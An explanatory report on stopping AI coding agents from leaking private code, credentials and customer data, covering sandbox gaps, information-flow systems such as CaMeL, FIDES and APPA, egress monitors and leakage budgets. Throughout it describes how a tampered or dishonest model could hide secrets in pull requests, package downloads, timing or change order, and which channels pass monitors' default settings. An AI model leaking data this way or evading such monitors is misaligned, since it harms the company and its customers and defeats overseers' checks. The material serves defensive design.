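Many sandbox settings mainly protect a computer from an agent's changes. Docker offers three arrangements for its agent sandboxes: no access to the user's files, direct access to the working copy, or a private clone of the repository. With a clone, the agent's edits don't reach the user's files until the user fetches them, but the agent can still read the code in the clone.

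According to Anthropic, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can by default write only to the project's directory, a temporary directory and any others the user has added. Arrange Act Assert, a practitioner's blog, warns that the default limits on reading are much looser, so a command may be able to open credential files elsewhere on the machine. A company should check what commands can read in its own setup before relying on the sandbox.

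Sometimes a program needs a file that the agent working on it must not see. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that works on fluid-flow simulation software, which includes a research group's unpublished models of materials and chemical reactions. The compiler has to read the files containing these models, but anything the agent reads goes into a record that leaves the machine.

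Roy listed 15 ways the files' contents could reach the agent. The tool's permission rules and its sandbox both covered two of them. The sandbox alone covered seven, the permission rules alone covered one, and neither covered the remaining five. Roy tried only two of the 15 and worked out the rest from documentation and the command line's behaviour, all for one setup. The counts therefore show where gaps can arise, but not how often an agent would get through them.

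The gaps arise because the rules match commands and file paths, but don't check which program is reading a file or where its contents will go. Roy's list of forbidden commands grew from 14 rules to 586 in five weeks. Over seven weeks the rules blocked 64 calls, and 54 of those chained several commands together, so harmless commands failed along with the forbidden one.

Other products have similar gaps. Copilot's cloud agent can read files that administrators have told Copilot to ignore. Roy quotes GitHub's statement that Copilot's command-line tool and its agent mode in code editors don't support that setting either. Cursor's developer acknowledges that the coding tool's ignore list cannot stop its agent from reading the listed files through the terminal.

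A broker would be more dependable here too. A separate account could hold the private files, build the program and send the agent a filtered reply. But compiler errors often quote the faulty line, which may come from a private file. If the reply is only "pass" or "fail", the agent won't have the information it needs to correct its work.

The payment company has an easier problem, because the refund module can run without most of the company's other code. The company can leave that code out of the agent's environment, which is safer than writing rules about who may open it.

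### Comparing two runs

The property the company wants is noninterference, which means that changing the secret changes nothing an outsider can observe. To define it, imagine two runs of the agent that are identical except for the secret. An ordinary program without random choices must produce the same output both times. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so its outputs can differ even when the secret stays the same. What must match is the probability of every possible output *y*, for any two values of the secret:

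*P*(*Y* = *y* | *X* = *x*<sub>0</sub>) = *P*(*Y* = *y* | *X* = *x*<sub>1</sub>)

Suppose the refund bug has two acceptable fixes, A and B. The agent writes A 70% of the time if a certain customer asked for a refund in March, and 60% of the time if not. Either fix would look normal, but noninterference fails because the choice depends on the secret. A receiver who thought the request was as likely as not can now guess whether it happened with 55% accuracy instead of 50%. The leak is only about 0.008 bits, but a standard statistical test would need about 350 runs with the request and 350 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

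The company doesn't need that test if the customer's record never enters the run. Both runs then start from the same material, so the probabilities match, even for a model trained to leak. The same is true of the password, as long as the broker's replies don't depend on it.

The refund module is different because a correct fix depends on where the module rounds amounts. Noninterference with respect to the module would require the agent to write the same fix whatever the module contained, which would make the agent useless.

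The company can sort its secrets by whether they are separable from the task. A secret is separable if a correct fix would be the same whatever the secret's value.

| What the agent might read | Does a correct fix depend on it? | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Database password | No | Use a placeholder and a broker |
| Real customers' test records | No | Invent records that show the same fault |
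| A week of logs | Only on the error messages | Copy those out without customer details |
| Code that reveals the planned sale of the company | No | Keep it in a separate repository |
| The refund module | Yes | Let the agent read it and control what leaves |

### Labels that follow the data

When the agent has to read something private, the company can at least keep track of where it goes. Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, combines the labels when data mix, and checks the result before anything leaves. The simplest labels are "public" and "secret", and anything made from both is secret. A more detailed label lists the people who may read the data. If engineers and support staff may read the logs, and engineers and contractors may read the refund module, then only engineers may read something that draws on both:

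{engineers, support} ∩ {engineers, contractors} = {engineers}

Anyone can read a public pull request, so the check would stop the agent from publishing a fix with this label.

It is hard to tell exactly which inputs influenced a language model's output, so the cautious approach is to assume that everything in the model's context, the text it currently has as input, influences whatever it writes next. After an agent opens a log, the variable names, comments and commit messages it writes all take on the log's label. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a system that, before each tool call, compares the labels of the context and of the data in the call with the company's policy.

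Labeling a model's output according to what the model has read is crude, but it works well against steganography. The label doesn't depend on how the output looks, so a perfectly hidden message gets the same label as a password pasted into a comment.

### CaMeL and FIDES

If the agent reads everything directly, its context soon has such a strict label that it can do very little. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, reduce this problem by dividing the work between two models. One plans the task and calls tools without directly reading data that would restrict it, while the other reads that data but has no tools. The planner can pass the data on by name without seeing its contents.

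*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES. When a tool's result would make the context's label stricter, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can ask a second model about the contents and limit the form of the answer. FIDES can include that form in the answer's label, because a yes-or-no answer carries far less information than free text can.

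Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which rules out direct flows of secret data to public places. Explicit secrecy doesn't cover what an observer might infer from which tools the agent calls, or in what order. They considered noninterference "too restrictive" because it would essentially forbid public actions after the agent had read a secret. They also assume that the model is trustworthy, so their guarantee is meant for planted instructions, not a tampered model.

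In CaMeL, the planning model writes a short program, and an interpreter runs it while tracking the labels. CaMeL has no comparable proof. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* that CaMeL's tracking could miss information a program reveals by leaving something unchanged. They also found that the code for retrying failed programs runs outside the tracker, so information about earlier failures can escape.

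### A machine-checked guarantee

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, the LLMbda calculus, and proved a form of noninterference for every program in it, including code that the model writes during a run. The proof is computer-checked in Lean, a language for formal proofs. It covers the interpreter that calls the model, and it holds even if the model is dishonest. But it assumes that each response depends only on the conversation so far, so it doesn't cover a model with a hidden memory of earlier sessions.

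The theorem allows one kind of leak. A run may fail to finish, for instance because a check blocks it, and whether it finishes may depend on the secret. If *d*<sub>0</sub> and *d*<sub>1</sub> are the chances of not finishing with two different secrets, then the distance Δ between the two distributions of public results satisfies

Δ ≤ (*d*<sub>0</sub> + *d*<sub>1</sub>) ÷ 2

If these chances are 2% and 4%, the distributions differ by at most 3 percentage points. If every run finishes, they must match exactly.

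The researchers tested an agent written in this language on 16 simulated banking tasks, three times each. With GPT-5.2 it completed 36 of 48 runs, and across three models it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Some tasks depend on endorsement, an explicit decision to treat untrusted data as trusted. Without it, the number of runs completed with another model fell from 36 to 30. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsement can't weaken the protection of secrets. The corresponding operation for secrets is declassification, an authorised decision to release them, and the secrecy guarantee no longer holds when it is used.

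### What to do with a blocked action

When a check blocks an action, the company can abandon the task or make an exception. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove in *APPA* that if the agent's label is too strict for a release, reading more data can't make the release permissible. The only exceptions in their system are an approval, an authorised transformation such as removing customer names, and a decision about data whose label was unknown.

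An approval in APPA covers one exact action and doesn't change the agent's label, so the agent can't reuse the approval for another action. The agent can also read restricted data in a temporary branch that returns only an answer in a fixed form. That answer can still reveal a few bits of information about the data, so the company has to decide whether to release it.

APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the model and the test, with no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs. On one set of office tasks, an agent completed 88% when APPA suggested remedies for blocked actions, but only 35% when the researchers removed those suggestions. APPA scored well above FIDES on those tasks, but Kravchenko and colleagues configured the FIDES policies themselves, so the comparison is weak evidence of which system is better. They state that APPA does not guarantee noninterference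 in general, and they exclude covert channels from a malicious model.

### The cost in completed tasks

*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) applies information-flow control to the command line, where coding agents do much of their work. A single command can open hundreds of files that it doesn't name, so Flowsh records which files a command opens and which servers it contacts, and combines their labels. It checks network requests before sending them and holds back changes to files until the command has finished.

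The table shows the share of ordinary tasks each system completed. The CaMeL results come from Garby and colleagues' reruns, and the Flowsh results are for an agent that could not ask anyone for approval.

| System | Test | Without enforcement | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Banking tasks, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| FIDES | Banking tasks, GPT-4o | 98.8% (ordinary planner) | 52.5% |
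| LLMbda | Banking tasks, GPT-5.2 | Not measured | 75.0% |
| APPA | Office tasks, three models | 90.0–92.5% | 88–90% |
| Flowsh | Office tasks, GPT-6.2 Sol | 94.1% | 58.8% |
| Flowsh | Command-line tasks, GPT-6.2 Sol | 77.9% | 61.8% |

The tests used different models and policies, so the table can't be used to rank the systems. The FIDES figures are for a model that is now old, and Costa and colleagues got better results with a stronger one. Microsoft (2026) has since added FIDES to its Agent Framework, but only as an experimental feature.

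None of these figures measures how much protecting a private repository would hinder the agent. The command-line tasks come closest to the refund bug, but Kim and colleagues labelled all the files in them as public. Their office tasks are more informative because some combined untrusted and confidential data, as the refund bug does if the complaint comes from outside. In those tasks, the agent completed only 6 of 27 runs without approvals, and 21 with an ideal approver.

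The policy in these tests also let the agent send confidential data anywhere as long as the agent had read nothing untrusted. This exemption is reasonable against planted instructions, but a tampered model could use it to send out any data. Kim and colleagues note that users can remove the exemption, which would mean more approvals and fewer tasks completed without help, but they did not measure these effects.

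### Declassifying the refund fix

The refund fix depends on the private refund module, so any system that tracks labels properly will mark the fix as private. The company can't publish it until somebody declassifies it.

Researchers classify declassification rules by what may be released, who may release it, and where and when. For example, the company might let an engineer on the refunds team release one finished fix to the public site after it passes its tests. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that ties each release to an exact text, a recipient and particular versions of the source data, and allows that release only once. This stops the agent from changing the code after the engineer approves it.

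If the approved text already contains a hidden message, the approval releases that message too. Let *F* be what the engineer means to release, which is the change in how the program rounds refunds, and let *X* now stand for everything private that the agent read. The code *Y* then reveals *I*(*X*;*Y*|*F*) bits beyond what the engineer intended. This can be up to ten bits if the engineer would accept any of 1,024 versions of the change. Before the approval, the labels blocked those bits along with the rest of the fix.

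Labels can still help the engineer decide, and they could come with a list of the private files the agent read. An engineer who learns that a rounding fix drew on the account-merging code has good reason to ask why, but may not notice the connection from the finished pull request alone. But Kim and colleagues say nobody has yet verified that this kind of information improves users' decisions. They also cite Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and pay less attention as the prompts accumulate. An engineer who has to declassify every pull request may soon do it out of habit.

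The company has more control over what *X* includes. If it removes the password, the customer records and the account-merging code before the agent starts, any hidden bits can only be about the refund module and the other material the agent needed. Ten bits of ordinary source code are little use to a competitor, who would need far more of the module to copy it. But ten bits could do damage if they revealed a short fact about the code, such as the location of an unfixed security fault, so the company should fix any such fault before it publishes anything from an agent that has read the module.

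## Limiting where the output goes and how much passes

A hidden message does no harm if nobody who can read it sees the code, so the payment company can also limit who observes the agent's work and how much of it they receive. The work may also be exposed to others besides the people who read the finished pull request, because the agent contacts other machines when it runs tests and installs packages. Jha and colleagues note that an agent that uses tools can affect the build server and connected services as well as the developer's machine.

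| Who can observe the agent | What they see | How the company can change this |
|---|---|---|
| Readers of the public repository | Finished code, comments, commit messages | Keep the work on a private branch, or publish it later |
| Package registries | The name, version and time of each download | Use an internal mirror |
| Readers of build logs | Anything the build and the tests print | Build privately and publish only the result |
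| Outside services, such as a web search or an MCP server | Everything in each request | Fix the list of destinations, or run the service in-house |
| The model's supplier | Everything the model reads and writes | Run the model in-house, or decide to trust the supplier |

Package registries are a possible leak route that is easy to overlook. By default, GitHub lets Copilot's agent reach the public registries for twelve programming languages. The npm registry publishes download counts, so a receiver who owns a rarely used package might learn something from its count without working at the registry.

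An internal mirror is the company's own copy of the packages it uses. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) gives an internal registry as its example of an address to approve. The company can approve the mirror, switch off the default list of public registries and stop individual repositories from adding their own entries. It should also stock the mirror in advance, because some mirrors fetch missing packages from the public registry on request, which can show people outside the company what the agent asked for.

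A private branch limits the code's readers to employees until the company publishes it. Delaying publication helps with secrets that expire. If the company replaces its keys every month and publishes the agent's code after six weeks, any key hidden in that code is already useless. News of the planned sale also stops being secret once the company announces it. Delay doesn't solve the problem for secrets that never expire, such as a customer's refund history. It also makes the shops wait six weeks for the fix for their missing cent, and delaying a security fix could do more harm than the leak.

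### When the approved destination is public

A list of approved destinations can keep a planted script from contacting an unknown server, but it can't prevent a leak through the public repository, which the company approved so that people could read the code.

The same problem affects large sites that host other people's material. Anthropic and Docker both warn that approving a domain as broad as github.com can create a path for leaks. Yet according to Docker's *Policies*, the "Balanced" setting for its sandboxes already allows code hosts and package managers.

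These lists also have gaps. In Claude Code, the sandbox's list applies to shell commands but not to the built-in web-fetching tool or MCP servers. By default, the sandbox's proxy checks the hostname but doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic says that any setup that allows outbound network traffic can still leak data the agent can read.

Restricting the agent's permissions works better here than restricting addresses. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a system for automated workflows in which the agent can read from GitHub but can only propose changes to it. When the agent has finished, separate programs check that each proposal is of a permitted kind, limit the number of proposals, and remove secrets and unwanted patterns. This would have stopped the agents that put internal screenshots in new public repositories.

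An agent confined this way could still hide a secret in a permitted pull request, and GitHub's threat model includes an agent that encodes secrets in public issues, pull requests and comments.

### One exit and a ledger

Metere's egress monitor, from May 2026, tries to limit hidden data sent to an approved destination. Metere assumes that an attacker controls what the agent sends and when, and knows how the monitor works, but has not broken into the machine that runs it.

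All outgoing text passes through one exit, where the monitor applies its filters in a fixed order. Each filter can pass the message, rewrite it, delay it or cancel it, and no later filter can reverse a cancellation. If a filter crashes while it is enforcing its rules, the monitor blocks the message. The filter that uses another model to rephrase the text is an exception. If that model is unavailable, the message is sent without rephrasing, so a company worried about leaks should change that setting.

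The order of the filters matters because each one works on what the previous ones left. The monitor first removes invisible characters and standardises the order of data fields, then looks for passwords. Next it estimates how much hidden data the remaining text could carry, and only then makes more drastic changes to spacing and wording. Limits on timing and volume come last.

A ledger records the estimate against the destination's budget of bits. For example, the scanner counts a block of *n* characters in base64, a common way to write arbitrary data as text, as up to 6*n* bits. Metere uses a "leaky bucket" for the budget, an allowance that refills at a steady rate. Once a destination has used up its allowance, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages.

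If the allowance starts at *B* bits and refills at *r* bits per day, the total the monitor can let through in *t* days is at most

*B* + *rt*

A starting allowance of 20 bits and a refill of two bits per day let up to 80 bits through in 30 days, just enough for a random 12-character password. If the same outsider can read the company's repository, issue tracker and package page, the three separate allowances add up to 240 bits, so the company should give destinations with the same readers a single budget.

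### Measuring what still gets through

To test the monitor, Metere wrote programs that hide random bits in messages and matching programs to recover the bits after filtering. Metere calculated the mutual information between each hidden bit and its recovered value. A drop from one bit of mutual information to zero counts as a 100% reduction.

A common shortcut for estimating leakage is to measure the share *a* of hidden bits the receiver gets right and calculate 1 − *H*(*a*), where *H*(*a*) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability *a*. Metere rejects this because it can report a leak where none exists. Suppose a filter destroys the message so thoroughly that the receiver's program always outputs zero. If 55 of 100 random hidden bits happen to be zeros, the program is right 55% of the time, and the shortcut gives 0.007 bits of leakage per hidden bit. But the mutual information is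 zero, because the output is the same whatever the hidden bits are.

The shortcut can also underestimate the leak, which is the more dangerous error. Suppose zeros always arrive correctly but half the ones turn into zeros. The receiver is right 75% of the time, so the shortcut gives 0.19 bits. The true figure is 0.31 bits, because a received one is always correct.

Mutual information measured on a small sample of hidden bits tends to come out slightly too high, because random guesses can correlate with the bits by luck. Metere subtracts a standard correction, which is about 0.007 for 100 bits. More seriously, the measurement covers only what one particular program recovered. A better program might recover more from the same filtered text, so a result of zero shows only that the program tested failed.

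### The test results

Metere ran 20 trials for each hiding place and setting. By default, the monitor enforces only a check for obvious credentials and the filters that shouldn't alter what a reader sees. The other filters record what they find but let the message through.

| Hiding place | Reduction with default settings | Reduction with every filter enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of invisible character, lookalike letters, order of data fields | 100% | 100% |
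| Spacing, repeated punctuation, synonyms, base64 blocks | 0% | 100% |
| Time between messages | Not reported | 100% |
| Average reported by Metere | 60.2% | 100% |

The 60.2% is hard to reconcile with the individual results. Metere says it averages eleven channels, but the paper's table lists ten, and the nine with a default result average 55.6%.

The average is not very informative, because a sender can choose where to hide the data. With default settings, four of the tested hiding places still carried their entire message. The monitor flagged all of these messages, but the receiver would still get the secret unless somebody reads the alerts and stops the messages before they go out.

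Releasing messages at a constant rate closed the timing channel, while rounding sending times to a fixed grid left about a fifth of it open. In a separate test of 40 trials per channel, standardising synonyms, contractions and active or passive phrasing reduced the receiver's accuracy to about chance.

However, Metere's company makes the monitor, and Metere wrote both the filters and the programs that tested them. The filters already had rules for every hiding place tested. The result therefore shows that the filters do what their designer intended, but it is much weaker evidence about a sender who hides data in choices that the rules don't cover. The sample is also small, so a fault that let hidden data through in one message out of 100 would have an 82% chance of never appearing in 20 trials.

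The filters were also designed for messages, not for source code that still has to run. Metere names long code blocks as legitimate traffic that strict enforcement could rewrite or cancel. Collapsing runs of spaces would break Python's indentation, and collapsing repeated punctuation could turn "==", which compares two values, into "=", which assigns one. For pull requests, the company would have to replace these filters with tools that rewrite code safely, but it could keep the single exit, the fixed order and the ledger.

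### What to charge for a code change

A budget limits the total leak only if the ledger charges each change for at least as many bits as it could carry. Metere deliberately overestimates, but the scanner looks for signs such as encoded blocks and text that won't compress, so it would probably charge little or nothing for an ordinary variable name, even if the agent chose that name to reveal a fact about a customer.

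Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) propose a safer rule in *L3M* but haven't implemented it. A ledger counts how much of each kind of secret an agent has read and how much the agent has sent since. The leak can't exceed the smaller of these two amounts. An agent that reads 64 bytes of confidential data and then sends two 50-byte requests can leak at most 64 bytes, not 100.

This ledger counts everything sent at its full size, because any byte could carry part of a secret. If the forty-line refund fix averages 40 characters per line, it counts as 12,800 bits, enough to hold 100 encryption keys of 128 bits each. This method can't understate a leak, but a budget that allows even one such fix also allows a whole key to leak.

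Eisenach and colleagues point out that the size of the text after any lossless compression is also a valid charge. The company could use a trusted language model as the compressor and charge each change its surprise, −log2 *q*(*y*), where *q*(*y*) is the probability the trusted model gives to the change *y*. For any sender, the average charge is at least the entropy of what it sends:

Σ *p*(*y*) [−log2 *q*(*y*)] ≥ *H*(*Y*) ≥ *I*(*X*;*Y*)

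The trusted model must not have read the secret. Otherwise it might assign a high probability to a password pasted into the code, and the password would count for almost nothing toward the limit.

This count would be much lower than the full size, but it would apply to honest agents too. If each fix counts as 40 bits, the earlier rough estimate for the refund fix, a monthly limit of 128 bits would allow an honest agent three fixes and block the fourth. A dishonest agent could still leak a 79-bit password through the three allowed fixes. Nobody has published a way to count the bits in pull requests that is safe and gives counts low enough to avoid this problem.

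It helps to reduce the choice of outputs before calculating how much they could leak. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that where the rules accept many equivalent outputs, the system either require a specific one or declare a larger leakage budget. It also warns that small leaks accumulate over a long history, so the company needs a running total of leakage as well as a limit for each change.

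For large secrets, even a crude limit on total output works. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the example of a data centre that lets only 10 GB of data out, so an intruder can't steal more than 10 GB, whatever method they use.

### Sending a choice instead of text

The company can get a much tighter limit if the agent that reads the secrets doesn't write the code. Eisenach and colleagues describe an arrangement in which one agent has the secrets but no network access, and a second has network access but not the secrets. The second agent offers a list of options, and the first replies only with the number of the option it chooses. With *N* options, the reply carries at most log2(*N*) bits, however much the first agent has read.

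For the refund bug, one agent could read the module and the invented test records and write four possible fixes. A second agent could try them against the real logs and customer records and reply with a number from one to four. At most two bits about the customers could then reach the published code. If none of the fixes works and the agents try again, each further reply could leak up to two more bits.

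The limit doesn't cover the refund module, which the first agent has to read. Any description of the fault that the second agent sends back also counts in full, so the first agent may have to work with very little help. The arrangement would suit faults that an engineer can reproduce with invented data but would be frustrating for faults that appear only in production.

### Limits on the number and size of changes

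Without a reliable estimate of how much each change could leak, the company can at least limit the number and size of an agent's changes. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* documents such limits for its automated workflows. By default, each run can open one pull request with at most 100 files. The system also refuses changes to package manifests and other protected files unless the company allows them.

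The size limit is too loose to protect a short secret. GitHub raised it from 1 MB to 4 MB, or about 32 million bits, according to its *Weekly Update* (2026) for 15 June. The refund fix is thousands of times smaller. For changes to an existing pull request, the check has also counted only what the agent added since its last push, according to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) for 27 April, so the limit applies to each push and not to the running total.

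GitHub stopped counting the whole difference because doing so had caused needless rejections on long-lived branches, and it raised the limit to help workflows with larger changes. It also gives the example of a workflow that routinely changes about 250 generated files and needs a higher file limit. A company that wanted a limit tight enough to restrict leaks would have to split up such jobs or exempt them.

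Limits on frequency have similar weaknesses. An example in GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* allows each user to start five runs per hour, and users who can write to the repository are exempt by default. If each run published one file carrying 24 hidden bits, a single user's 120 runs per day could leak 22 encryption keys of 128 bits. GitHub designed these controls to stop runaway workflows, and the numbers are reasonable for that purpose.

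Publishing in daily batches is less burdensome, but the company should also control the order within each batch. Ten changes can appear in about 3.6 million orders, so their order alone can carry almost 22 bits of a secret. Sorting the changes by ticket number removes that choice without extra work for the developers.

A tighter limit on the number of changes may also suit reviewers. GitHub's *Example* of automated maintenance advises teams to match an agent's output to the time they have for review. Maintainers who found the default rate too high made the agent run less often instead of switching it off.

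If the company cut its publishing from 100 files a day to ten, leaking a megabyte at 24 bits per file would take about 91 years instead of nine, but a 128-bit key could still leak in less than a day.
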